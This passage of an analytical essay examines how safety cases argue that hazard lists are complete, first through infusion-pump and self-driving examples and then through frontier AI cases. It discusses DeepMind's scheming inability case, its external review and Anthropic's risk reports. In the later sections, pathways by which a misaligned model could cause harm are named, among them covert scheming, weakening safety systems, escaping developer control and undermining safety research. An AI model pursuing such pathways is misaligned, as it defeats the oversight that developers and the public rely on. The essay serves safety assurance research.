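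To use this in the risk budget, the manufacturer also needs to know how often incidents happen and how serious they are. If there is one incident in every 1,000 infusions, and about 2% of incidents are of a new type, then new types occur in about 2 in 100,000 infusions. If one in a hundred of those causes serious harm, the rate of serious harm from new types is about 2 in 10 million infusions, which is within the pump's allowance of 5 in 10 million. The one-in-a-hundred figure is the weakest part of this estimate, because familiar incidents may be a bad guide to how serious unfamiliar ones are. The 2% could also easily be wrong by a factor of two, because it is based on only four types that were each seen once.

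The Good-Turing estimate is particularly useful for self-driving cars, where much of the danger may come from a very large number of rare situations. Suppose a car handles 1,000 kinds of situation badly, and each occurs once in a million miles. The car meets one of them every 1,000 miles on average. After 100,000 miles of testing, the engineers will have seen about 95 kinds, nearly all of them only once. If they fix all 95, the car will still meet a situation it handles badly about once every 1,100 miles. Using the Good-Turing estimate, the engineers could have predicted from their test data that about 90% of further such events would be of a kind they had not seen.

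The estimate works only if the future resembles the past. A new drug, or a new city for the cars, can bring types of event that could not have occurred before. Events also have to be reported, and an injury from a wrong bag may not be. The estimate also depends on how finely the events are sorted. If the manufacturer puts all 200 reports under "device problem" or "user problem", no type occurs only once and the estimated chance of a new type is zero. The manufacturer should therefore fix the categories before looking at the result, and make them narrow enough that each type calls for its own control.

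### What harm-free use can establish

The manufacturer can also skip the list altogether and count harm. If the true rate of serious harm from unlisted hazards is p per infusion, the chance of seeing none in N infusions is:

(1 − p)ᴺ ≈ e⁻ᵖᴺ

This falls to 5% when p × N is about 3. After N infusions without such a harm, the manufacturer can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3 ÷ N. The pump's allowance of 5 in 10 million therefore requires 6 million harm-free infusions. If one harm occurs, the requirement rises to about 9.5 million infusions.

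A short trial could expose a very dangerous pump, but it can't confirm that the risk is as low as the manufacturer claims. Suppose the ten hospitals complete their 20,000 infusions in the first six months and nobody suffers serious harm from an unlisted hazard. The upper limit on the risk is then 3 ÷ 20,000, or 1.5 in 10,000, which is 300 times the allowance.

The number of infusions needed is inversely proportional to the fraction of serious harms that staff recognise and report. If they recognise and report only half, the manufacturer needs 12 million infusions instead of 6 million. The infusions also have to resemble those the claim is about. Six million infusions in hospitals that buy their drugs ready-mixed would be weak evidence about hospitals where nurses mix the drugs themselves. If a few hospitals supply most of the data, the result will mainly reflect how those hospitals work.

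Statistical testing is just as demanding for self-driving cars. American roads have a little over one death for every 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that its cars cause fewer than one death per 100 million miles, a company would need them to drive 300 million miles without a death. It can get useful evidence sooner by counting minor crashes, which are much more common, but then it has to argue that the cars' minor crashes are a good predictor of their fatal ones. If it updates the driving software during the test, it also has to argue that the update introduced no new danger, which requires another hazard analysis.

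## Searching for missing claims and unanswered doubts

A manufacturer could list every hazard of its pump and still write a bad safety case. Suppose its engineers tested the flow rate with water, but one of the drugs the pump delivers is much thicker. The overdose and underdose branches both cite the tests, but nobody has explained why a pump that is accurate with water should be accurate with that drug, so the argument is missing a warrant. The author might also have left out a claim, such as that the pumps on sale have the same motor as the ones tested. Or an engineer might have a report of three pumps that stopped during a trial, which no branch cites.

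Hazard analysis is unlikely to find these gaps, because analysts study the pump and the gaps are in the argument about it. Finding them requires searching for defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt the argument.

In an interview for Embedded's *Paint the Iceberg Yellow*, Chris Hobbs, who works on safety at the software company BlackBerry QNX, describes an easy way to find missing claims. Before anyone collects evidence, he shows the argument to everyone with a stake in it and asks whether they would be convinced if the evidence existed. They typically say that it's good but that they would also like something else. How well this works depends on who is asked. If no nurse sees the pump's argument, nobody may notice a missing claim that a nurse would have caught.

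### How Assurance 2.0 records a doubt

In Assurance 2.0, the stricter form of CAE, a reviewer can attach a defeater to any part of the diagram. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) allows a defeater as vague as "I think there's something missing here". Until somebody investigates it, the software treats that part of the argument as unsupported, along with every claim that depends on it, up to the top. The developers cannot declare the safety case finished while even one doubt is open.

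The investigator builds a small argument under the defeater, and there are three ways to settle it:

- **Sustained.** The doubt is right, so the developers change the argument and perhaps the system. They can then mark the defeater as "addressed" and keep it as a comment.
- **Refuted.** The doubt is wrong. The investigator shows this with contrary evidence, or with a further defeater that attacks the reasoning behind the first. The record stays for later readers with the same worry.
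- **Accepted.** The authors can't remove the doubt, but they explain why it is unlikely enough, or minor enough, to tolerate as a residual risk.

Bloomfield and colleagues use the example of an electric light that an electrician has just installed. The claim that the light is OK rests on three narrower claims, that the bulb, the switch and the wiring are OK, and on a side-claim that these are the only cases to consider. A defeater attached to the side-claim is that the decomposition has overlooked cases, because any of the three might work now and fail soon. The investigator refutes this for the bulb, which is a long-life LED, but nobody looks into the switch or the wiring. The defeater is therefore neither established nor refuted, which leaves both the side-claim and the claim that the light is OK unsupported. Bloomfield and colleagues respond by dividing the case into one branch for now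 and one for the future.

Nobody had defined "OK", and a reviewer would not have found this gap by checking the list of parts.

These rules rightly let a reviewer's doubt count without proof. GSN can also record challenges, but experts must judge how far the effect of a successful challenge spreads. Neither notation helps with a doubt that nobody raises. Bloomfield and colleagues leave the search for defeaters to a separate document.

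### Arguing that the system is unsafe

One way to search for missing claims and doubts is to write a counter-case, which Bloomfield and Rushby define as an assurance case for the negation of the top claim. For the pump, the writer would argue that it is not acceptably safe for hospital use, and would look for ways this could be true, such as the pump stopping, a wrong bag or a confused nurse.

SCSC's *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021) compares including a negative argument to a court hearing the prosecution as well as the defence. SCSC allows the negative argument to be a separate document or part of the main one, but insists that it must exist in some form and that whoever accepts the risk must consider it. Leveson has recommended that certification should try to show that a system is unsafe. SCSC worries that doing only this would replace a positive bias with a negative one.

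The comparison with a court is imperfect because each side in court has its own lawyers, whereas a manufacturer may ask the same engineers to write both arguments. Those engineers have little reason to make the second argument strong, so a different team should write it, preferably one that gets credit for the problems it finds.

The standard of proof also differs from that of a criminal trial. Suppose reviewers writing a counter-case suspect that nurses often hang the wrong bag, but hospitals keep no count. The reviewers can't show that the pump is unsafe, and the manufacturer can't show that it is safe. A criminal court would acquit, but in Assurance 2.0 a claim can be true, false or unsupported, and here the claim that the pump is safe is unsupported. A failed counter-case is evidence of safety only if the reviewers would probably have found a problem had there been one.

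### Eliminative argumentation

In *Eliminative Induction*, Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2013) build the whole argument out of doubts, an idea they take from Francis Bacon. In their view, a claim is justified only to the extent that somebody has eliminated the reasons for doubting it, so a successful test counts only if it removes a doubt. Another thousand flow-rate tests with water would not remove the doubt about the thick drug.

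They distinguish three kinds of defeater, using the argument that Tweety can fly because Tweety is a bird:

- A rebutting defeater contradicts the claim: Tweety is a penguin.
- An undermining defeater attacks the evidence: Tweety is actually a bat.
- An undercutting defeater attacks the step from evidence to claim: Tweety is a bird of a flying species, but too young to fly.

Their main example is the keypad of a medical device. The claim is that the designers have dealt with entry errors caused by the keypad. Three rebutting defeaters are that a user may press two keys at once, that users may read the markings differently, and that one press may register twice. They then write down the rule that connects these to the claim: if the designers have dealt with all *identified* design errors, they have dealt with the entry errors. This rule suggests an undercutting defeater, that the designers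 have not identified all the relevant design errors. A hazard-directed argument has the same weak step, but with this method whoever writes the argument has to state it.

Goodenough and colleagues respond to the doubt about the markings with two pieces of evidence, a design review that found no ambiguity and a log with no recorded user errors. They raise six doubts about this evidence and consider four eliminated: the reviewers might have seen an old design, the review might have been poor, the log might be inaccurate, and there might have been too few trials. The two remaining doubts are whether the users were typical and whether the conditions were. They write the result as 4|6, read as "four out of six".

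### The list of doubts needs a completeness argument too

To show that the pump is safe by elimination, an author lists the ways it could be unsafe, d₁ to dₙ, and refutes each one. The conclusion follows only if:

the pump is unsafe IMPLIES d₁ OR d₂ OR … OR dₙ

This is logically equivalent to:

NOT d₁ AND NOT d₂ AND … AND NOT dₙ IMPLIES the pump is safe

If each d is a failure to control one of the five listed hazards, this is the original step from the five branches to the top claim, and it needs the same premise, that no other hazard matters. Reversing the argument adds nothing to its logic, so any advantage must come from how people think when they look for faults.

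Goodenough's 2015 slides, *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument*, describe an eliminative argument as one that "identifies all sources of doubt", but no author can know that they have identified them all. The 2013 paper more carefully acknowledges that people can always find additional doubts, and says that most newcomers to the method find this disturbing.

The score makes the problem worse. An author who thinks of one doubt and removes it has 1|1, which Goodenough and colleagues call total confidence, while an author who thinks of twenty and removes nineteen has 19|20. Goodenough and colleagues advise readers to look at the number of remaining doubts instead of the ratio, but the careless author still scores better, with none remaining against one.

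Graydon (2016), in *Defining Baconian Probability for Use in Assurance Argumentation*, finds another fault. The notation comes from the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen, who meant it as a rank, like first or second place, and ranks can't sensibly be added. Goodenough and colleagues count defeaters as if they were all equally important. The count also depends on how the author divides the doubts. In one example Graydon cites, the same evidence for the same claim gives 3|4 or 1|2.

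Cohen's original method partly answered the completeness problem, but eliminative argumentation has lost that answer. Cohen assumed that each field of science has an established list of relevant variables, each known to be able to falsify some hypothesis in that field, ordered from most to least damaging. Graydon retells his example of Karl von Frisch, who wanted to know whether bees can tell colours apart. Von Frisch trained bees to find sugar on a blue card, then varied the shape, smell and other features in case the bees were using those. The list of things to vary came from the field's experience, and the person defending the hypothesis could not shorten it.

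Safety engineers could compile a similar list from doubts that have defeated earlier arguments, such as test equipment out of calibration or a report on an old version of the design. A careless author would then have to answer every doubt on the list, and could not report 1|1 by raising a single doubt and answering it. The list would be least useful for new kinds of system, because engineers have little experience with them.

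### When to stop doubting

Every answer to a doubt raises another doubt. Hobbs (2019), in *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation*, gives the example of training records as evidence that programmers are competent. The records may be accurate, but the teacher may have been presenting the course for the first time, and the course may have concentrated on the wrong programming language and taken place two years ago. Evidence about the teacher would raise further questions, and whoever writes the assurance case has to stop somewhere.

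Goodenough and colleagues stop looking for doubts when a point is so obvious that no further doubt is credible. In a later version of the method, which Graydon describes, the author ends each line of argument with one of two marks. "OK" means the step is true by definition. "Assumed OK" means the author thinks another doubt would be unproductive, though a reviewer may disagree. Bloomfield and colleagues stop when the author has settled every doubt and judges the case indefeasible, meaning secure against credible new information. They admit that this judgement may rest on a hazard analysis, "which can never be declared perfect".

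All three rules rely on the searchers to judge when they have searched enough. "Assumed OK" is the most transparent because it shows readers exactly where the author stopped, but it can look as finished as an assumption in GSN.

It would be better to measure how well the reviewers search. A colleague could plant ten gaps in a copy of the pump's argument, for example by deleting a claim or substituting an old test report. Suppose the reviewers find seven of the ten, along with 14 genuine gaps. If genuine gaps are as easy to find as planted ones, there are about 14 ÷ 0.7 = 20 genuine gaps, and six have not been found. The true number is probably higher, because somebody was able to think of every planted gap, and some genuine gaps may be harder to think of. But reviewers who stop because they have run out of ideas would still get a low score.

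### What engineers found when they looked for doubts

Hobbs demonstrates confirmation bias with a game. He shows people the numbers 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 and asks them to work out his rule by proposing what could come next. They try 12, 14 and 16, learn that these fit, and wrongly announce that the rule is even numbers. Some keep going past 40 before anybody tries a number like 137, which also fits. The rule is that each number must be larger than the one before. People discover it only by trying a number they expect to fail.

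People who write safety cases may make the same mistake, and the notation might encourage it. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) describes an experiment on whether the notation influences the structure of the argument. Hobbs later cited it as "some evidence" that GSN leads to confirmation bias. An effect on structure wouldn't show that people who use another notation overlook fewer dangers, which is what a regulator would want to know.

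The most useful evidence about eliminative argumentation comes from BlackBerry QNX, which makes an operating system for cars, trains and medical devices. Auditors accepted all six safety cases that the company prepared for it between 2010 and 2016. The company wrote each argument twice, in GSN for the auditors and as a network of probabilities for its own engineers. For the 2018 certification, it added eliminative argumentation to GSN. Hobbs reports that this exposed more than twenty problems that everyone had missed, and in the Embedded interview he puts the number at about 25. Some were trivial, but others took longer to fix and led the company to send its certification body thirteen formal requests, each admitting a departure from the standard and setting out a plan to correct it.

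One problem involved a rule that programmers must publish the results of an automatic check whenever they submit a code change for review. The programmers said they followed it, and an audit of random samples supported this. But when asked whether they could think of any occasion when somebody had *not* followed it, some said they had been worried for a while, because programmers did not always publish new results when they revised code after a review. The company also discovered that its safety bulletins to customers sometimes went out late, and that the errors it injected to test the system did not fully represent real ones.

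This is impressive for a product that had passed six times, but it is one company's account of its own work. Nobody prepared the 2018 safety case the old way for comparison, and a fresh look after two years might have found some of the problems anyway. Hobbs says an audit could have found every example he describes. There is also no estimate of how many problems the new method missed. Much of the benefit may have come from asking the question the other way round, which needs no special notation.

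Hobbs also mentions design faults, but his worked examples are all about procedures and tests. They are good evidence that the method finds unsupported claims and counter-evidence that staff already knew about, and much weaker evidence that it finds new hazards.

The effort required may limit how widely engineers use it. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) reports interviews with nine practitioners and safety experts about assurance cases in general. They valued the cases for communication between disciplines, but complained of poor tools, a poor fit with the rest of the development process and a shortage of experienced people. Recording every doubt gives those experienced people more work. At QNX, however, the total work fell because the company no longer needed the second version of its argument.

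A single doubt can also affect many branches, which a tree diagram doesn't show. Hobbs, Joyce and Lapenna (2025), in *Enhancing Sensitivity Analysis in a Safety Case Argument*, became interested in this after somebody discovered that test equipment had been out of calibration, which put every test that used it in doubt after the safety case had been issued. They took an example safety case for a train control system, with 58 claims and 42 items of evidence, and labelled the evidence with details such as who produced it, who approved it and when. A program then looked for suspicious patterns and flagged a 29-page report that one person had approved in under three hours. The same person had approved almost all the verification reports, and doubting those approvals reduced the calculated confidence in the top claim by about 68%.

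The program finds only the patterns it has been programmed to look for, and Hobbs and colleagues call the list of possible shared factors "potentially endless". They suggest that a language model could do the scanning instead. A model might find patterns that nobody had programmed, but its list of doubts would need the same scrutiny as a person's. A fair way to test it would be to plant gaps in the argument and see whether the model finds them.

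Hobbs and colleagues also include a number for whatever a safety case's author has left out. In one example, the claim that the designers have dealt with the system's hazards depends on the claims that the analysts identified all the hazards and that the designers mitigated each one. They add a "leakage" of 0.1, so confidence in the top claim cannot exceed 90% even if both supporting claims are certain. This is a sensible way to stop an author from reaching 100% confidence, although the example gives no reason to choose 0.1 over 0.01 or 0.3.

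### Three doubts about the pump's hazard list

Suppose the pump's manufacturer claims to have identified every hazard that matters and offers a HAZOP report by a competent team as evidence. A reviewer could attach one defeater of each kind.

**Rebutting doubt.** The manufacturer can't refute "Unless a nurse can hang the wrong drug," because on the figures used earlier, wrong bags cause 1 serious harm per million infusions, which is the regulator's entire limit. It has to change the pump and add this hazard to the list. If it adds a barcode reader that catches nine wrong bags in ten, the risk falls to 1 in 10 million, the same as the limit for each of the other five hazards. With six listed hazards at that limit, the allowance for everything else falls from 5 to 4 in 10 million. The analysts also have to consider harm the barcode reader could cause, such as by rejecting the right bag in an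 emergency.

**One undermining doubt is that the team's diagram left out the hospital pharmacy.** Somebody who did not draw the diagram should follow a bag from the pharmacy to the patient and note every person and device that handles it. If the diagram includes them all, this answers the doubt. Otherwise, the team has to correct the diagram and repeat the HAZOP for the missing parts.

**An undercutting doubt is that a competent HAZOP of the right diagram can still miss a hazard that matters.** Suokas's comparison with accident reports showed that this can happen. A second team or incident reports would reduce the doubt but not remove it. The manufacturer has to accept the remaining doubt as a residual risk, and either show that it fits within the 4 in 10 million or limit the claim to a few hospitals and a short period.

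## How the dispute plays out in safety cases for frontier AI

Companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, can't predict everything people will use their models for, so an author who starts from hazards has to search a very large space of possible ones. The author can instead start from a general claim about the model, such as that it lacks an ability it would need to cause severe harm, to rule out listed and unlisted dangers together. Researchers have published examples of both designs, and outsiders have examined one of them in detail.

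### An argument over two hazardous events

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that AI developers should start their safety cases from hazards. All three work at the University of York, where Kelly and his colleagues developed hazard-directed arguments. They criticise what they call "alignment safety cases", which AI companies, the UK AI Security Institute and independent researchers have been sketching since 2024. Their writers usually justify using safety cases by citing their record in nuclear power, aviation and other industries. Feakins and colleagues point out that this record is a good reason only if AI developers also adopt the practices behind it, and find that developers often haven't.

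Their main complaint is about timing. A traditional safety case grows with the system, from the first design to decommissioning, and explains which decisions made the system safer. Safety cases for AI mostly address whether a finished model is safe to release, and rely on tests for dangerous abilities. Feakins and colleagues compare this with aircraft, which are safe because of careful engineering decisions throughout development rather than because they didn't crash in tests.

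Feakins and colleagues also question how developers decide which harms a safety case should cover. Many AI safety cases cover only catastrophes, which one influential framework defines as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. They ask whether goal misspecification, where a system pursues a goal its developers did not intend, becomes a hazard only when the damage would pass that threshold. A threshold shortens the list of hazards, but an author can apply it only after using hazard analysis to work out how bad each one could get.

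Their alternative is a GSN argument with the top-level goal that a frontier AI system "does not lead to catastrophic impact". For each hazardous event the developer has identified, the safety case author argues that the developer controls it during development, at deployment and afterwards. The two events in the example are the model helping somebody make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training while hiding different aims.

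For CBRN weapons, they sketch how an author might reason about residual risk. The model's training data is too large for the developer to remove all the relevant information. The developer therefore trains the model on human feedback to refuse dangerous requests. This is imperfect, so the developer also trains the model to reason about safety rules before it answers. Whoever is responsible for the risk then decides whether to accept what remains.

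Feakins and colleagues do not argue that two events are enough. In an appendix, they call them "two of many potentially hazardous events". The argument as drawn is roughly:

the developer controls CBRN risk AND the developer controls deceptive alignment IMPLIES the system does not lead to catastrophic impact

This also needs the premise that no other hazardous event could lead to a catastrophe, which is the same as p₆ in the pump's argument. A large cyberattack is an obvious counterexample. The notation includes markers for confidence arguments, where a completeness argument could go, but the example doesn't include one. The example shows well how a developer could deal with a known hazard from training to retirement, but it gives no reason to think that anyone could list every hazard.

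Feakins and colleagues admit that it is currently unclear which hazardous events a developer should identify, and cite work by Hilton and colleagues (2025) from the UK AI Security Institute. That work leaves open which top-level claim to argue for, which notation to use, and how far current training encourages models to deceive. The last question affects the length of the hazard list, because each way training can encourage deception is a cause somebody has to control. In older industries, regulations and standards settle some of these matters before an author starts writing a safety case. Frontier AI has few such standards, and Feakins and colleagues think it is an open question who should decide which hazards count.

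A list of AI hazards also raises a problem that hardly arises for a pump. Engineers usually rank risks by combining probability with severity. Feakins and colleagues note that if there were even a negligible chance of an existential catastrophe, the severity would appear to be infinite. On that view, any unlisted route to such a catastrophe would outweigh everything on the list. They suggest using the ALARP principle to address this, but an author can apply it only to identified risks.

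### Why start from a claim about the model

If a model can't write working code, nobody needs to list the ways it could sabotage software. This is the attraction of a general claim about the model: it might cover many pathways to harm that nobody has thought of. The small syringe in the pump example worked in the same way, because it prevented a harmful overdose whatever the cause. In logical form, the argument is:

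1. Every pathway to severe harm requires ability A.
2. The model lacks A.
3. Therefore, the model can't cause severe harm.

The author no longer needs a complete list of pathways, but the first premise covers all of them, including the unlisted ones, so it serves the same purpose as a completeness argument. How well it does so depends on the reason for believing it. That reason is a measured volume for the syringe, but for an AI model it is usually a theory about how harm happens in organisations, and one credible pathway that doesn't need A would refute it.

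A developer can also say which pathways a general claim fails to cover. In a pilot report on its model Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) argues that its general evidence gives strong reassurance about pathways in which the model would have to work reliably for a long time without detection, but less about harm that could result from a one-off action. The company then lists pathways and states how much reassurance about each comes from the model's abilities, its goals, Anthropic's ability to detect and respond, and factors specific to that pathway. This mixed structure is sensible because the general claims may reduce the risk from unlisted pathways, while the list shows where those claims are weakest.

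### Google DeepMind's scheming inability case

In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro that relies much more on general claims. It concerns scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that conflict with the developers' intentions. The top-level claim is that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", so DeepMind does not have to show that the model has good aims, which would be harder.

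The argument has two branches. In one, DeepMind claims that a misaligned model would need two abilities to cause severe harm: stealth equal to that of the most skilled humans, and at least basic situational awareness. Situational awareness here means knowing facts about language models and how companies deploy them, being able to use those facts, and looking for more. In the other branch, DeepMind claims that the model lacks at least one of these abilities, and cites its performance on test tasks. The logic is valid:

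severe harm IMPLIES (stealth AND awareness)

NOT (stealth AND awareness)

so NOT severe harm

The first line is the completeness premise. DeepMind considers three kinds of sabotage, affecting code, research and decisions, but the conclusion depends on the claim that every route to severe harm, whether or not it is on that list, requires both abilities.

The premise also determines how much confidence the test results justify. Suppose a reviewer is 90% confident that the model lacks stealth and 90% confident that it lacks awareness. If severe harm requires both abilities, and the two judgements are independent, the argument fails only if both are wrong, which has a 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, chance of happening. The reviewer can then be 99% confident in the conclusion. If either ability alone is enough, both judgements have to be right, and confidence falls to 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. If some severe harm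 requires neither ability, the tests provide no reassurance about that harm.

DeepMind's support for the premise is fairly thin. For stealth, it argues by analogy that ordinary oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging or taking over a company, so a model under comparable oversight would need comparable skill. DeepMind itself lists reasons to doubt this. AI systems can act faster than people, may have other superhuman abilities, and may receive weaker oversight because strong oversight costs money. For awareness, it cites two sources as expert consensus, but one of them also describes alignment failures that require no situational awareness.

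### What the external review found

In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) examined the argument using Assurance 2.0. Six people each worked about one day a week for three months, roughly four person-months of work. They had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified the intended top-level claim before they started and could comment on a draft. Each reviewer first read the safety case alone. The team then checked its scope and logic, modelled the system, developed risk pathways, weighed the evidence and wrote counter-cases.

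Barrett and colleagues had trouble working out what the safety case covered. DeepMind doesn't define "severe harm", so they chose their own threshold for a single incident: more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties. "Internal deployment" might mean use within Google DeepMind or across all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Android, Search and Google Cloud. The "AI model" might be the language model alone or might include its tools, memory and monitors. The reviewers' diagram of a realistic deployment has eleven components, and they say DeepMind tested only the language model.

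They also couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment or written it only as research. They held it to the standard of a deployment decision, which may be stricter than DeepMind intended. They praise it as unusually explicit about its argument and uncertainties, and say its gaps reflect the state of the field.

Barrett and colleagues say that DeepMind provides no completeness argument. The three kinds of sabotage appear in an informal narrative rather than in a hazard log with causes, consequences and severity. Nothing indicates that anyone followed a recognised method of hazard analysis. The argument also lacks side-claims to justify its steps, including claims about completeness and about whether the parts interact.

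To test the premise about stealth and awareness, the team worked out pathways of its own.

| Pathway | Does it need situational awareness? | Does it need top human-level stealth? |
|---|---|---|
| A misaligned model weakens safety systems, and a later model exploits this | Probably | No |
| Staff rely on AI so much that they no longer understand or control their own systems | No | No |
| A misaligned model causes severe harm directly | Yes, but the deployment can supply part of it | Less than DeepMind assumes |
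| An employee mistakenly gives an AI agent too much access | Helpful, not necessary | Helpful, not necessary |

If any row is right, the premise is false for the top-level claim as DeepMind words it. The over-reliance pathway doesn't require a misaligned model. A defender could reply that DeepMind's text is about harm *through scheming*, and that scheming requires some stealth by definition. This reply preserves much of the premise by narrowing the conclusion. Harm from over-reliance or a careless employee then falls outside the safety case, and somebody has to address it elsewhere. DeepMind's wider safety framework covers misuse, AI research and misalignment, but the reviewers note that it doesn't cover combinations of these, or harm from mistakes.

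The narrower claim also leaves a dispute about how much stealth a scheming model would need. The safety case relies here on the claim that humans under default oversight can't cause severe harm, to which Barrett and colleagues offer two counterexamples. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. In both cases, a change reached a privileged system without stealth and the ordinary checks failed.

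CrowdStrike is the stronger example. Knight Capital lost less than half of the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm and nobody died, so it didn't meet their definition. Both incidents were accidents, and DeepMind's diagram isn't restricted to people who are trying to cause harm, though DeepMind could say that it meant only them. Even so, an accident that gets past ordinary checks is a reason to doubt that those checks would stop a deliberate act. The reviewers mention a closer parallel only in an appendix. The French bank Société Générale lost about €4.9 billion in 2008 after a trader concealed unauthorised bets.

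The tests were also narrower than they looked, because nine of the eleven awareness tasks tested nearly the same ability, noticing that a configuration file has to be changed to finish the work. The reviewers judged the results moderate evidence that the model couldn't reliably do the test tasks, but only weak evidence that it lacked the abilities in a real deployment. They recommend that DeepMind argue that the model lacks both stealth and awareness, instead of at least one. This would address pathways that need only one of them, but not those that need neither.

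Their other recommendations are mostly about information that developers should give reviewers:

- the decision that the safety case supports, and definitions of the harm, the system and its surroundings;
- a hazard log "together with an argument for completeness";
- an analysis of risk pathways that goes beyond the threat the developer has in mind;
- the remaining doubts, with reasons for accepting them;
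- the period the claim covers, and the changes that would end it.

The last item matters because DeepMind says the case also applies to the model's immediate successors within four months. The argument depends on the model lacking planning ability and awareness of its situation, but a developer will be working to improve both because they make a model more useful.

Barrett and colleagues also advise reviewers to work out their own pathways before seeing the developer's, and then compare the two. This fits the evidence that separate teams find different hazards and that a shared starting point can lead both to miss the same gap. Barrett and colleagues say that with closer contact they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing pathway analysis before doing more work.

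They brainstormed their own pathways as a group and give no argument that the list is complete. They mention further possibilities that they did not investigate fully, such as many copies of a model acting together. Their criticism still holds, because one credible pathway is enough to refute a claim about all pathways. But a developer could not adopt their list and assume that it covers every pathway that matters.

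The review is weaker evidence for Assurance 2.0 itself. Bloomfield helped create the method, and no other team reviewed the same safety case using a different one. The reviewers also report that many of the problems were obvious on first reading, especially to people with more experience of AI and safety assurance. They may have found some of the problems because they were experienced and had permission to be critical, rather than because of the method.

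### Reusing the case for a robot company

An inability argument would be particularly useful to a company that buys an AI model and can't inspect how the developer trained it. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, tried to reuse DeepMind's argument for such a company. They invented RobotCorp, whose robots work alongside people in car factories and laboratories. Its chief executive wants a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5 to write the robots' software. A team of four, with two people in support, spent 12 weeks on the exercise.

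DeepMind's argument did not transfer well, because it concerns deployment inside Google and depends on Google's oversight. Barrett and colleagues conclude that the inability case was really a control case, meaning an argument that the surrounding safeguards would stop the model. Customers get the model without those safeguards. The harm threshold was also too high for RobotCorp, which could not accept a single death or a loss above $10 million, a hundredth of the loss that the reviewers had counted as severe harm.

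The team then compared DeepMind's argument with ordinary safety engineering practice, in which engineers first list the hazards and pathways and then make an argument about each one. They were surprised that DeepMind claimed scheming could cause no harm without stealth and awareness, but had not shown that every risk pathway requires them. Their remedy was to divide RobotCorp's argument by pathway and add controls.

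RobotCorp's top-level claim is that the chance of unacceptable harm from the agent over the next three months is below 1 in 10,000. The team divides this risk as follows:

| Source of harm | Allowance | Where the argument is |
|---|---|---|
| Human malice | 1 in 20,000 | In a separate safety case |
| Mistakes, without malice or scheming | 1 in 40,000 | In a separate safety case |
| Scheming by the agent, without human malice | 1 in 40,000 | In this safety case |

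The allowances add up to 1 in 10,000. This is a clear improvement on DeepMind's argument, because a reader can see which part of the argument is supposed to cover each kind of harm. But three quarters of the allowance is assigned to safety cases that the team left outside the project. The allowances within the scheming branch also don't add up yet. The team divides that branch into harm through the robots' software and harm to RobotCorp's other systems, but gives the software the whole 1 in 40,000, which leaves nothing for the other systems. The team says it has not yet set these allowances.

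One side-claim is that each split sends every harm scenario to exactly one branch, and that a scenario with several causes goes to the branch for the dominant cause. The team attaches a defeater saying that nobody has tested this rule on mixed cases. Mixed cases could be common. If an outsider tricks an employee into giving the agent more access, and the agent then misuses it, the scenario could belong in the malice, mistake or scheming branch. Whoever writes each branch may assume that someone else has covered it.

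For the robots' software, the team relies on three kinds of protection: DeepMind's inability argument, checks on the agent's code, and physical limits on the robot. The team expects to drop the inability argument from later versions. The physical limits are the most promising protection against causes nobody has listed. If hardware keeps a robot's arm too slow and weak to injure anyone, it doesn't matter whether bad code came from scheming, a mistake or something nobody considered. RobotCorp would still have to show that the limits hold and are strict enough for people working next to the robot. The team has gathered no evidence for the new controls, so it changed the decision from whether to deploy the agent to whether to pay for more safety work.

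The team also recorded a doubt about the claim "All residual risks identified", because continued use of the agent may change how employees behave in ways nobody can foresee. They rated this doubt as high in severity, left it open, and said that more evidence or better arguments can't resolve it. They are probably right about the claim as worded. An allowance for unidentified risks, like the one in the pump's risk budget, might be defensible if the company monitored staff behaviour and limited the agent's use at first, but the team didn't include one.

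The team found more gaps when they read guidance from Britain's National Protective Security Authority on the risk from human insiders. Their argument hadn't considered an agent that influences employees, or one that helps an outsider get access. They had assigned misuse to a separate safety case, but concede that in real work this could mean they had focused on the wrong pathways. Adding a decomposition by pathway did not make the list complete, and reading one document written for another purpose was an easy way to find omissions.

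Barrett and colleagues recommend that AI developers supply customers with component safety cases, as suppliers do in other safety-critical industries. These would state the conditions under which a claim holds and the known ways the model fails, so that customers can identify hazards without having to reconstruct them. They think a true inability case, which makes no assumptions about oversight, would be very useful to customers. But they doubt that such arguments will remain possible for the most capable models, and cite a 2026 incident in which an OpenAI agent showed stealth and situational awareness.

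### How developers' risk reports deal with missing risks

Anthropic's reports since the 2025 pilot vary in structure. The main sections of the *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 are claims about the model: what earlier models and the training process suggest it would be like, what the alignment assessment found, and why the model couldn't have undermined that assessment. The *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview sets out specific pathways before presenting the evidence.

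Anthropic's broader Risk Reports cover several kinds of danger. In the February 2026 report, the company says it focuses on "a small number of particularly salient catastrophic risks". It chose this scope without claiming that other risks are small, which readers could easily forget when they see a summary of the ratings.

In its August 2026 report, Anthropic comes much closer to an explicit completeness argument. It names eight pathways by which a misaligned model could contribute to a catastrophe. They include interfering with safety research, escaping the company's control and undermining decisions in a major government. Anthropic then divides the total risk from misalignment into three parts:

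total risk = risk through the eight pathways + risk through other pathways + risk from misalignment that somebody caused deliberately

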